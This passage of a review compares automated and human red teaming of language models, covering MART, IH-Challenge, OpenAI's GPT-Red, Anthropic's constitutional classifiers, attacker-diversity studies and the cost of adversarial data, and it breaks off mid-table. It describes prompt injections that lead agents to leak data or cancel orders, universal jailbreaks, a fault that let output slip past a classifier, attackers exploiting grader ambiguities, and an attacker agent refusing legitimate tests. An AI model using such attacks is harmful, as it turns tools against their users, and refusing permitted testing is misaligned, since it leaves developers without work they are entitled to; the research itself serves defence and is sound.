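Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, trained an attacker and its target against each other at Meta. Both started from the same 65-billion-parameter language model, which could follow instructions but had little safety training. The attacker first learned from about 1,700 human-written attacks. Each round then had four steps:

1. The attacker writes new prompts modelled on those that worked in the previous round.
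2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker. Answers that were both safe and helpful become training data for the target.

The target model therefore learned mainly from attacks it had already resisted. This is consistent with the trials of human-written questions, in which examples the model answered correctly were also worth keeping.

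The researchers tested the result on two fixed sets of human-written prompts, one from Meta and one from Anthropic. The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model and human raters classified as unsafe. Llama 2-Chat is a Meta assistant that went through extensive human red teaming.

| Model | Meta's prompts, reward model | Meta's prompts, people | Anthropic's prompts, reward model | Anthropic's prompts, people |
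|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the four rounds | 31.4% | 17.2% | 26.7% | 12.1% |
| After the four rounds | 4.8% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The study's headline result, an 84.7% reduction in unsafe answers, was measured by the same reward model that had selected the training data. Human raters found a reduction of 53.7%. The target model may have learned to write answers that the reward model scores as safe, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the reward model also missed unsafe answers from models that had not trained against it. On Meta's prompts, it flagged only about half as many unsafe answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as people did.

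Llama 2-Chat did better on both sets, and more than 350 people had worked on its red teaming. But it also had far more safety training data of every kind, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people or models should write the attacks. The attacker's success rate fell from 30% in the first round to about 10% by the fourth, and Ge and colleagues stopped because too few useful examples remained. They expected further progress to need other attack methods or human red teamers.

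The developers also tried training on attacks from an automatic search. These attacks were among the most successful in the first round, but training on them only modestly improved the target's results on human-written prompts. The search produced ungrammatical text that the target soon learned to recognise, and people rarely write that way.

Trained attackers tend to repeat one successful attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) addressed this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker's reward was the product of several scores, including one for success and one for differing from its own earlier attempts, so a successful copy of an old attack received a low reward.

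Against GPT-4 Turbo, an attacker trained only to maximise success succeeded 96% of the time, but its variety score was 0.02, where 0 means that all the attacks are alike. The full method succeeded 79% of the time with a variety score of 0.14. Plain prompting scored 0.24 for variety but succeeded only 1% of the time. The full method's attacker often ignored its assigned goal and drew out some other unsafe answer, and it succeeded only about 3% of the time when judged by the question specific to that goal. These experiments measured the attacks and did not test a target trained on them.

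### A live test with 127 people

*IH-Challenge* (March 2026) describes a method for training on machine-written attacks and a live test of the result. Its dataset trains a model to obey a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. Each task consists of an instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, a blank space for the attack, and a short program that checks whether the model's reply violated the instruction.

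The attacker is a language model without safety training. It writes an attack, tries it on the current version of the target, receives the program's verdict and revises, up to a fixed number of tries. Only its final attack goes into training. The attacker is not updated, but its attacks get harder because it has to revise them against an improving target.

The dataset also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential. A model trained without them resisted slightly more attacks (95.7% instead of 94.1%) but did worse on tests for unnecessary refusals (83% instead of 95%). Training only on attacks can therefore make a model look safer partly by making it refuse too much.

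For the live test, OpenAI hired 127 remote workers in the United States and paid them extra for successful attacks. The workers could revise their attacks after seeing the replies. One version of the trained model also had an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checked whether each reply broke any rules.

| Target | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
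|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that training on machine-written attacks can protect a model against people who adapt their attacks. The workers tried harder against the trained model and still succeeded less than a third as often. The monitor's contribution is less certain. The two percentages correspond to about 31 and 19 successful tasks, and the difference is slightly less than twice its standard error. The workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored version.

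The test used the same 19 kinds of task as the training data, so only the workers' attacks were new. The workers were also not specialists, and about half had bachelor's degrees, in a wide range of subjects. The trained model did better on old human-written attacks from TensorTrust, an online game about guarding passwords, where its score rose from 86% to 94% in one version and from 76% to 91% in another. But those tasks also resembled the training data. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversations, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

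The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the finished model. Its success rate started low but climbed throughout training, so the model still had weaknesses that its original attacker had not exposed. In each of these experiments, either the attacker or the target stayed fixed. The researchers suggested training both at once, which OpenAI did on a much larger scale with GPT-Red.

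### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red is an attacker model that Wallace and colleagues trained at OpenAI and described in July 2026. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and learned through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train together. Each round works as follows:

1. A program picks a task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or fixing code, and one of several target models.
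2. The program chooses where the attack will go, such as one email or search result, and what it should achieve, such as making the agent send private data to an outsider.
3. GPT-Red writes drafts, tries them on the target and revises them, then submits one final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, for example those that change material a real outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns a reward of 0.
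5. The target continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The target must also finish the user's task, so it cannot earn its reward by refusing everything. The validity checks stop GPT-Red from earning rewards for attacks that would be impossible or harmless in practice. For example, in tasks about harmful advice, the checks reject a prompt that already contains the dangerous information and only asks for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

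Some doubtful successes still pass the checks. Wallace and colleagues give examples of attacks that exploit an ambiguity in the target's instructions or in the program that grades the reply, and they say their attackers often do this. Training on such cases penalizes the target even though it has not clearly done anything wrong.

Using several targets helps keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. When the targets resist different kinds of attack, no single trick works on all of them, so the attacker gets more reward by finding each target's particular weakness. In one test with nine targets, attacks that GPT-Red had developed against one target did not always work on the other eight. When the researchers trained attackers against targets that did not improve, the attackers became better at beating those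 targets but worse at beating unfamiliar ones.

A smaller experiment on tasks from *IH-Challenge* compared training attacks from a fixed attacker that could not test its drafts, a fixed attacker that could, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The target trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on separate tests. This is better evidence about training data than a comparison of finished products, because the researchers changed only the attacker. However, all three attackers were machines, so the experiment does not show how machine-written attacks compare with human-written ones.

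### GPT-Red and the human attackers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection competition that were not in its training. They replaced the human-written attacks with model-written ones targeting GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, with no special training and limited to one attack it could not test first, roughly matched the human attacks. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did far better still. OpenAI reports on its website that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

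The website says that both sides attacked GPT-5.1, but the figure of 13% is hard to match to the competition's own results. Dziemian and colleagues published details that rule out several explanations:

- **The share of scenarios in which anyone beat GPT-5.1.** The organisers' collection of successful attacks includes 109 that beat GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario. People must therefore have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The figure could be lower only if OpenAI's copy of the competition left out many scenarios.
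- **The share of attempts that succeeded.** No model in the competition had a rate above 8.5%.
- **The success rate of those 109 attacks when replayed on GPT-5.1.** Attacks on OpenAI's models worked again on the same model at least half the time.

Two other explanations fit better. OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.1 by replaying all 2,679 successful attacks in the collection, 96% of which people had written for other models. The 13% may instead be the share of people's final submissions that succeeded, which was 12.8% across all models. Either way, the figure is an average over individual human attacks, not a measure of what the competitors achieved together.

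Neither account gives the number of queries GPT-Red needed to reach 84%. GPT-5.1 was added to the competition late, and people made fewer attempts against it than against any other model. GPT-Red also had advantages over the human competitors. It had been trained against close relatives of GPT-5.1, and possibly GPT-5.1 itself. During training it often had access to the probability of each word in the target's reply, while the competitors could see only what the agent said and did.

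GPT-Red beats a typical human attack by a wide margin, but the result doesn't establish that it beats the best competitors or the whole field, because the pooled human figure could be far above the minimum of 32%. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues nine months earlier, the best person did slightly better than an automated search, but that search had no special training.

Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may "find novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red". The comparison could not test for new scenarios, because the competition's organisers set each scenario and the attacker's goal in advance.

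GPT-Red also relied on people to choose the target, set the goals and provide a simulation for practice when it attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, it achieved all three goals: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

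### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, then tested the model in several ways. In the table, a direct prompt injection is one the attacker types into the conversation instead of hiding in an email or web page.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
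| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | None succeeded |
| One class of attack that an early GPT-Red had discovered | 4.1% succeeded, compared with 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row covers the most demanding tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left certain datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of the robustness training. GPT-5.6 still failed often on some of these tests, although Wallace and colleagues warn that faulty labels and grading make a perfect score impossible on some of them.

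The rates in the first two rows are low partly because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had learned to attack by training against models up to GPT-5.5. In *IH-Challenge*, a new attacker trained against the hardened model kept improving. The equivalent test here would be to train a new version of GPT-Red against GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the attacks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train the models in between. According to OpenAI's website, the robustness training did not affect the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

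### Why replayed attacks are an easier test

GPT-5.6's perfect score on the human attacks is encouraging, because Wallace and colleagues say they kept those attacks out of training. A live test would still be harder, because people could revise the attacks that failed.

The replayed attacks also came from a contest against older models, so none was designed to exploit GPT-5.6's weaknesses. Many had failed even when the organisers replayed them on the models they had originally succeeded against.

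GPT-5.6 may also have trained on similar attacks. The attack class on which it improved from 5% to 96% was the most successful strategy in the human competition, and GPT-Red had discovered it independently. This counts in favour of machine-written training data, because GPT-Red found an attack that many people had also found. But it means the replayed attacks partly test a weakness that OpenAI already knew about and had trained against.

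Even a perfect score does not rule out rare failures. If OpenAI replayed all 2,679 attacks as independent trials and none succeeded, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 0.1%. At 0.1%, 12,000 live attempts would still produce about 12 successes, and competitors made roughly that many attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. New kinds of attack could succeed more often, and the replay does not measure how often.

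After training on *IH-Challenge*, the model's score on one of OpenAI's static prompt injection tests rose from 44% to 100%, but the live workers still succeeded in 11.7% of their tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so the figures do not measure how much easier the static test was.

People did test GPT-5.6 for a different risk from the competition's prompt injections. OpenAI's safety report for the model describes expert and outside testers who looked for gaps in the safeguards against severe harm, alongside an automated search that used over 700,000 hours of processor time.

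### Safety classifiers trained on synthetic data

The longest live tests involve classifiers that monitor an assistant's conversations and block harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers at Anthropic, mostly on machine-written data. They began with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies on those topics, and other programs translated them, paraphrased them or disguised them with known attack methods. An attacker model, given descriptions of known methods, wrote further attacks. Human knowledge entered the data through the list and the descriptions.

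The researchers wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a subject. They invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards for success. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to the unprotected model's.

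The classifiers in this live test were prototypes that also refused many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues later built a more practical version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more of real users' requests than the assistant did without it. In tests with automated attacks, this version blocked over 95%, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. An attacker model that trains against the classifier alone could not have found this fault, because it was in the surrounding software.

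In further testing, people beat classifiers of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for that design and two improved ones. It counts an attack as a high-risk weakness if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Classifier design | Queries by red teamers | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks |
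|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier reads the request, another reads the reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier reads the request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier screens everything, and a stronger one checks what it flags | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Many of the attacks on the original design worked because one classifier was given the reply but not the request. Anthropic responded by changing the classifier's input, and kept the same general method of producing synthetic training data. The people in this test had exposed a design flaw that more training data might not have fixed.

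The evidence that the second design is better is limited. It had about half as many high-risk weaknesses per query as the original, but that rate is based on only two weaknesses. If both designs were equally robust, the second would have two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time. The only universal jailbreak against the second design took 100 hours to find, while the four against the original took an average of 27 hours.

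The zero in the last row also depends on who took part. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues then built a final system that also uses signals from inside the assistant's model. It refuses only 0.05% of real traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of human red teaming, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

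## Measurements of variety and coverage

A success rate shows how often attacks work, but not which weaknesses the attacks never tested. This matters for training because a model can learn to resist one kind of attack and remain vulnerable to others. Researchers try to measure the variety of the attacks and their coverage, which is how many of the possible failures they reach. Coverage is harder to measure than variety because nobody has a full list of the possible failures.

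### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measures compare wording. One is Self-BLEU, which Perez and colleagues used. Another is the share of three-word sequences in two attacks that appear in only one of them. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no sequence in common, so two paraphrases of one attack can score close to 1.

A second approach turns each attack into an embedding (a list of numbers) and measures the angle between two embeddings. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of that angle, so it is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. This distance can be small for paraphrases, but it also depends strongly on the topic.

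Researchers can also sort the attacks into categories, such as kinds of harm or countries mentioned, and count how many categories the attacks cover. The count depends on a list of categories written beforehand, so an attack that fits none of them doesn't raise the count, however original it is.

None of these measures counts ideas, as three invented sets of 100 attacks show:

| Invented set | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Kinds of harm | Ideas |
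|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trick on one topic, reworded 100 times | High | Low | 1 | 1 |
| One trick on ten topics | High | High | 10 | 1 |
| Ten tricks on one topic | High | Low | 1 | 10 |

The second set scores well on all three measures, even though a single fix might stop every attack in it. The third set looks repetitive on two of the measures but exposes ten times as many weaknesses.

### Success rises while variety falls

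Attackers trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat whatever works. Perez and colleagues' most successful attacker, for example, kept reusing a single word. Two studies from November 2026 tracked this loss of variety step by step. In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and its target together, using small, freely downloadable models. Each round updated the attacker twice and the target once. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals.

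Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, compares the trained attacker with the same attacker before training:

retention = (sum over goals of the average distance now) / (sum over goals of the average distance before training)

The measure is the cosine distance between two attacks written for the same goal, so that differences in topic don't affect the result. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, or 60% of its original value.

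After 12 rounds, retention measured on a fresh set of attacks was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over those rounds, the share of goals the attacker achieved on its first attempt rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. The attacks became less varied only late in training. In two of the runs they first became more varied, with retention reaching 1.41 in one and 1.66 in the other, so a developer who checked only the first few updates could have concluded that training increased variety.

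Part of the fall occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which may make the fall look more certain than it is.

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. One run updated the target as before, another left the target fixed, and a third updated the target but halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each change to the attacker smaller. The success rates below are for attacks on the original, untrained target.

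| Measure | Target updated | Target fixed | Target updated, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker's variety narrowed sooner against a fixed target than against one that kept learning, even though an improving target blocks more attacks and leaves fewer that work. After 12 attacker updates, at the end of the sixth round, the attacker facing the fixed target had kept about half its variety, compared with 89% for the one facing the learning target. By the end of the twelfth round the two were almost equal, so updating the target seems to have delayed the narrowing but not prevented it.

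The gap at the halfway point is probably exaggerated. The three runs of the first study, which also updated the target, had retentions of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point, so 0.891 was unusually high. Each condition in the comparison ran only once, and the two attackers already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before their targets differed.

### A reward for success alone

Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. For each goal, the attacker writes 16 attacks, and each earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training then gives each attack a weight:

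weight = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. The four successes get the same weight whether they use four different ideas or all use the same one.

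This would narrow the attacks only if the successful ones were already more alike than the rest, as they were in both studies. In the first study, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set in all 72 attacker updates. In the second, attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, even when the target stayed fixed.

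The explanation is plausible but unproven, because no run changed the reward. One classifier also judged every attack, so the attacker may have converged on something the classifier tended to accept. Training on only about a third of each batch probably didn't cause the narrowing, because that third was as varied as the whole batch. Very large updates probably didn't cause it either, because the slower attacker narrowed without any.

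The records also show how much the choice of measure matters. Near the end of the run with an updated target, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words, yet the three-word measure had hardly moved from its starting value of 0.95. Two 60-word attacks that share only a four-word opening have in common just two of their 114 distinct three-word runs, which gives a distance of 0.98. In one run of the first study, a developer who looked only at categories would have seen an improvement, because the attacks became more evenly spread across strategies. But attacks with the same strategy and goal became much more alike, and their average distance fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

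Even the embedding measure doesn't show how many different ideas the attacks contain. Tava points out that paraphrases of one template can look like different attacks, and no person sorted the attacks by strategy.

### Rewarding variety directly

If rewarding only success causes the narrowing, adding a reward for variety should reduce it. Beutel and colleagues had some success with this in 2024, and GPT-Red's several targets serve a similar purpose. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried a variety reward with an attacker meant to work on any goal that a developer describes in plain language.

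The NVIDIA researchers first had a large model list specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request. Each prompt to the attacker, a small model called Qwen3-8B, combined one example with one disguise. A judge model decided whether the attack had worked, and the attacker learned from the result.

The best attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on. On new kinds of goal, such as getting a model to write code that relies on nonexistent software packages, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%, and an attacker trained against a different target reached 38%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because a language model judged success on the familiar kinds of goal, while simple detection programs judged it on the new ones.

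Training made the successful attacks slightly less varied on average. The drop may have been small because each prompt supplied a different example and disguise, whereas Tava's attacker had to choose its own approach. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones tended to write more varied attacks.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for differing from a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model had written. In one set-up, the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's, and success rose on new goals but fell slightly on familiar ones. When they added the reward to the set-up that had previously worked best, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. They gave success and variety equal weight in both cases and did not have the computing power to try other weightings.

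It is also unclear what the extra variety consisted of, because when the researchers read the attacks, they could not identify any new features in those from the attacker with the variety reward. An attacker could in principle earn this reward by repeating one attack that was far from the fixed set. Beutel and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing each attack with the attacker's earlier attempts.

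### What human attackers leave out

People have blind spots too, and paying them by the task can encourage repetition, as with the templates that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers used. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that contractors missed the most serious failures. The researchers trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character is newly hurt, then hired contractors to write continuations with injuries that the classifier would accept as harmless. A tool showed the contractors which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

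The contractors mostly found indirect or implied injuries. One researcher rated the severity of ten of their attacks on the final classifier, and the worst only implied that a character's father was already dead. But after about an hour of attempts with the same tool, one of the researchers found a continuation in which a character plainly dies.

A developer with only the contractors' attacks could have concluded that only borderline failures remained. But the evidence against this is one researcher's success, which has other possible explanations. The researchers attribute it partly to using different rules of thumb from the contractors, but they also knew the system well and could look for the worst failure instead of producing a steady supply of valid ones. A labelling mistake also makes the contractors look worse, because the people who checked the attacks had no "unsure" option and so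 counted some doubtful cases as injuries.

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker. They had no automatic way to tell whether a text described an injury, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Many of these were harmless texts that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and the model's output had little variety. Current models are much better at judging whether a text describes an injury.

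The weaknesses people find also depend on which model they are attacking. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and colleagues had 115 trivia writers produce 1,213 questions, some meant to fool a search-based system and others a neural network. The questions aimed at the search-based system also fooled neural networks, but those aimed at the neural network hardly affected the search-based system. A large and varied human-written collection may therefore cover only one model's weaknesses.

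### Deciding which failures to look for

Measuring coverage requires first deciding what counts as a failure. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described one approach, used at a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Participants had to show that a language model departed from the published description of its intended behaviour, and that it was statistically likely to do so again. Judges spent the whole weekend reading the reports by hand.

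CSET concluded that software makes repeated testing easier but cannot determine which failures to test for, and that organisations will probably still need subject experts. This was an observer's judgement, since the exercise did not compare experts with programs. It is also slightly dated because language models can now generate thousands of goals, though a person still has to decide which ones matter for a given product.

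Attacker models sometimes refuse to attack, which leaves gaps in coverage that people can fill more easily. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* quotes a developer of one such agent, which had refused legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the requests as harmful. Models with strong safety training are most likely to refuse on subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, so an automated set can have the fewest examples where a failure would be most serious. The attackers in *IH-Challenge* and *Constitutional Classifiers* had no safety training, which avoids the problem for developers who have access to such a model.

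### Human prompts as seeds

Researchers often say that people are better than models at finding harms that depend on culture or context. Image generators are well suited to testing this claim, because an innocent request can produce a harmful picture. In one case, a prompt that mentioned only a weekly religious service produced pictures of worshippers from a single faith.

Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, used human prompts like this one as starting points for language models. Their method, Seed2Harvest, has four steps:

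1. Choose 1,000 seed prompts from a public contest called Adversarial Nibbler, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence.
2. Sort the contestants' notes on how they attacked the models into seven strategies.
3. For each seed and strategy, have four language models write five new prompts each.
4. Keep the four least similar of these 20 prompts, which gives 28 per seed.

The language models refused some requests, which left 27,650 new prompts. The researchers compared these with the human seeds and with two smaller machine-written sets, one made using only the seeds and the other using only the strategies. Three classifiers checked the resulting images: NudeNet for nudity, the Stable Diffusion filter mostly for sexual content, and Q16 for a wider range of inappropriate content.

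| Set | Prompts | Places named | Entropy of places | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Stable Diffusion filter | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 | 58 | 5.28 | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Machine, seeds only | From 1,000 seeds | 186 | 6.34 | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Machine, strategies only | 1,050 | 130 | 5.99 | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Combined | 27,650 | 535 | 7.48 | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

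The combined set names nine times as many places as the human set, but it is also about 28 times larger, and larger sets contain more rare names. Entropy takes account of how evenly the names occur. A set with entropy H is as varied as one that names 2^H places equally often, which is about 39 places for the human set and 179 for the combined set. By this measure, the combined set is about 4.6 times as varied, although this measure also tends to rise with set size.

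The strategies-only set allows a fairer comparison because it is almost the same size as the human set, and it still names more than twice as many places. This is partly because swapping place names was one of the seven strategies the language models were instructed to use, much as Google's AART worked from its list of regions. Both of the smaller machine sets also relied on human work, since people supplied the seeds and the strategies.

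In the attack tests, the combined set did better than the human prompts on the Stable Diffusion filter but worse on the other two classifiers. Its result on Q16, the only classifier of the three with a broad scope, was more than a third lower. The comparison favored the human prompts because their figures come from images that contestants had submitted as failures, while the new prompts were run through five image generators with no such selection.

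These classifiers detect cultural harm poorly. They missed at least a quarter of the images that contestants submitted, even if they never flagged the same image. NudeNet flagged 31% of the images from prompts based on the bias seeds, while Q16 flagged only 6%, so many of the apparent successes in the bias category may have been nudity. A classifier that processes one image at a time also cannot detect that every image shows the same religion.

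Quaye (2024) reports in *Lexically-Constrained Automated Prompt Augmentation* that an earlier version of the idea, which used only two strategies, kept about 72% of the human prompts' failure rate. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Scale Gap* that a later version, which extended Seed2Harvest to three datasets, covered about 20 times as many places and demographic groups on average, with success rates similar to those of the human prompts. They argue that automated methods lack the social and linguistic knowledge to detect subtle failures. The comparison of the four sets does not test that claim, because every machine-written set drew on human examples or strategies.

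Some of the human advantage may have come from being able to see the images. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) points out that most earlier attacker models worked only with text, although this kind of harm appears only in the image. In its own method, one model revises the prompts and another judges the results, and both examine the images as well as the text. People may still be needed to recognise stereotypes that the judging model misses.

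### What human creativity adds

Wallace and colleagues suggested in 2018 that human creativity could reveal tactics for automatic methods to copy later. Whether people still find tactics that automatic methods miss depends on what counts as new.

Models have a clear advantage in producing new wording. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-3 to turn 1,492 human-written training attacks into 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still misclassified. Contractors took longer to beat the classifier after it was also trained on these paraphrases, so rewording can help training somewhat even when it adds no new idea.

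Seed2Harvest and AART both show that models also do well at adapting a known attack to new settings, such as another country or product, once they have a list or an instruction to follow. But this evidence covers only what the prompts mention, not whether they expose harms specific to those settings. People's advantage is knowing which settings matter, but no study here has measured it by giving people and models the same open-ended instructions.

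The case for human creativity is strongest for new classes of failure, but it rests on individual discoveries: the direct death that Ziegler's colleague found, the kind of attack missing from Anthropic's crowdworker data, and the software fault that a participant exposed while testing Anthropic's classifiers. In the first two cases, the researchers' own staff found something that paid contractors or crowdworkers had missed, not something a machine had missed, so these cases show the value of expertise more than a general human advantage.

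GPT-Red independently found the 2025 competition's most successful class of attack, and programs broke tasks on GPT-5.4 mini that seven experts had not. It is unclear whether those tasks involved new ideas, because the experts' results record which tasks failed but not how many distinct weaknesses were responsible. To compare human and automated attackers properly, researchers would have to let both attack the same model without a fixed list of goals, then have people group the successes by underlying cause without knowing which source produced them.

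## What each source costs

A program that keeps repeating itself can still be the better buy if its examples are cheap enough. To find out, a developer needs the price of a usable example, which can be many times the price of an attempt:

cost per valid example = F/N + g/(pq) + v/q

- F is the set-up cost, such as running pilots or training an attacker model, and N is the number of valid examples that share it.
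- g is the cost of one attempt, including the target model's reply.
- p is the share of attempts that fool the target.
- q is the share of those apparent failures that are valid.
- v is the cost of checking one apparent failure.

If a share p of attempts fool the target and a share q of those are valid, the developer has to check 1/q apparent failures to get one valid example, and each apparent failure takes 1/p attempts. Suppose that set-up costs $1,000 for 2,000 valid examples, an attempt costs 5 cents, a check costs 30 cents, p is 10% and q is 50%. Each valid example then costs $0.50 for set-up, $1.00 for attempts and $0.60 for checking, or $2.10 in total. If attempts were free, the total would fall to $1.10. Spreading the set-up cost over millions of examples would also remove most of the 50 cents, but the 60 cents for checking would remain.

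### Paying people to fool a model

In the live test in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, crowdworkers earned $0.20 per question plus $0.50 for each confirmed failure. Against the model trained without synthetic data, 17.6% of questions produced a confirmed failure, so each failure cost 0.20/0.176 + 0.50 = $1.64. Against SynQA, which was also trained on synthetic data, the rate was 8.8% and each failure cost $2.77. These rates are averages across workers, and the workers who wrote the most questions succeeded less often, so dividing total pay by total failures gives higher costs of $1.79 and $3.49. None of these figures includes the expert's time for checking.

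Because workers were paid by the question, the payment per failure rose less than the time each failure took. Workers spent about ten minutes per failure against the weaker model and 28 minutes against SynQA, and their hourly earnings, including bonuses, fell from about $10.40 to $7.40. At $15 an hour, the rate that Kaushik and colleagues aimed for, the writing would have cost about $2.60 per failure against the weaker model and $7.00 against SynQA.

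Other projects raised their pay as the target models improved. Nie and colleagues paid more in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, with a bonus for each model failure that other people confirmed. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and expected such costs to keep rising as models got harder to fool. They argued that a dataset could still be worth the higher price if it stayed difficult for longer. That is reasonable for a test, and Adversarial NLI did stay difficult for years, but lasting longer as a benchmark doesn't make an example more useful for training.

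Hiring more skilled writers may not lower the cost of each successful question. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), who are trained linguists, report trying to fool a leading question-answering model themselves. Working alone, they fooled it with 21 of 49 questions, a far higher rate than the crowdworkers achieved, but each success took about 26 minutes because they spent so long on every question. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time per success, and groups of three needed 73. They call pairs almost as efficient as one person, but this is true only of elapsed time, since two people working for 23 minutes use 46 minutes of paid time.

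The next table collects the main human figures. The last column is worked out from the published pay, counts and success rates.

| Source | Pay or budget | What it works out at |
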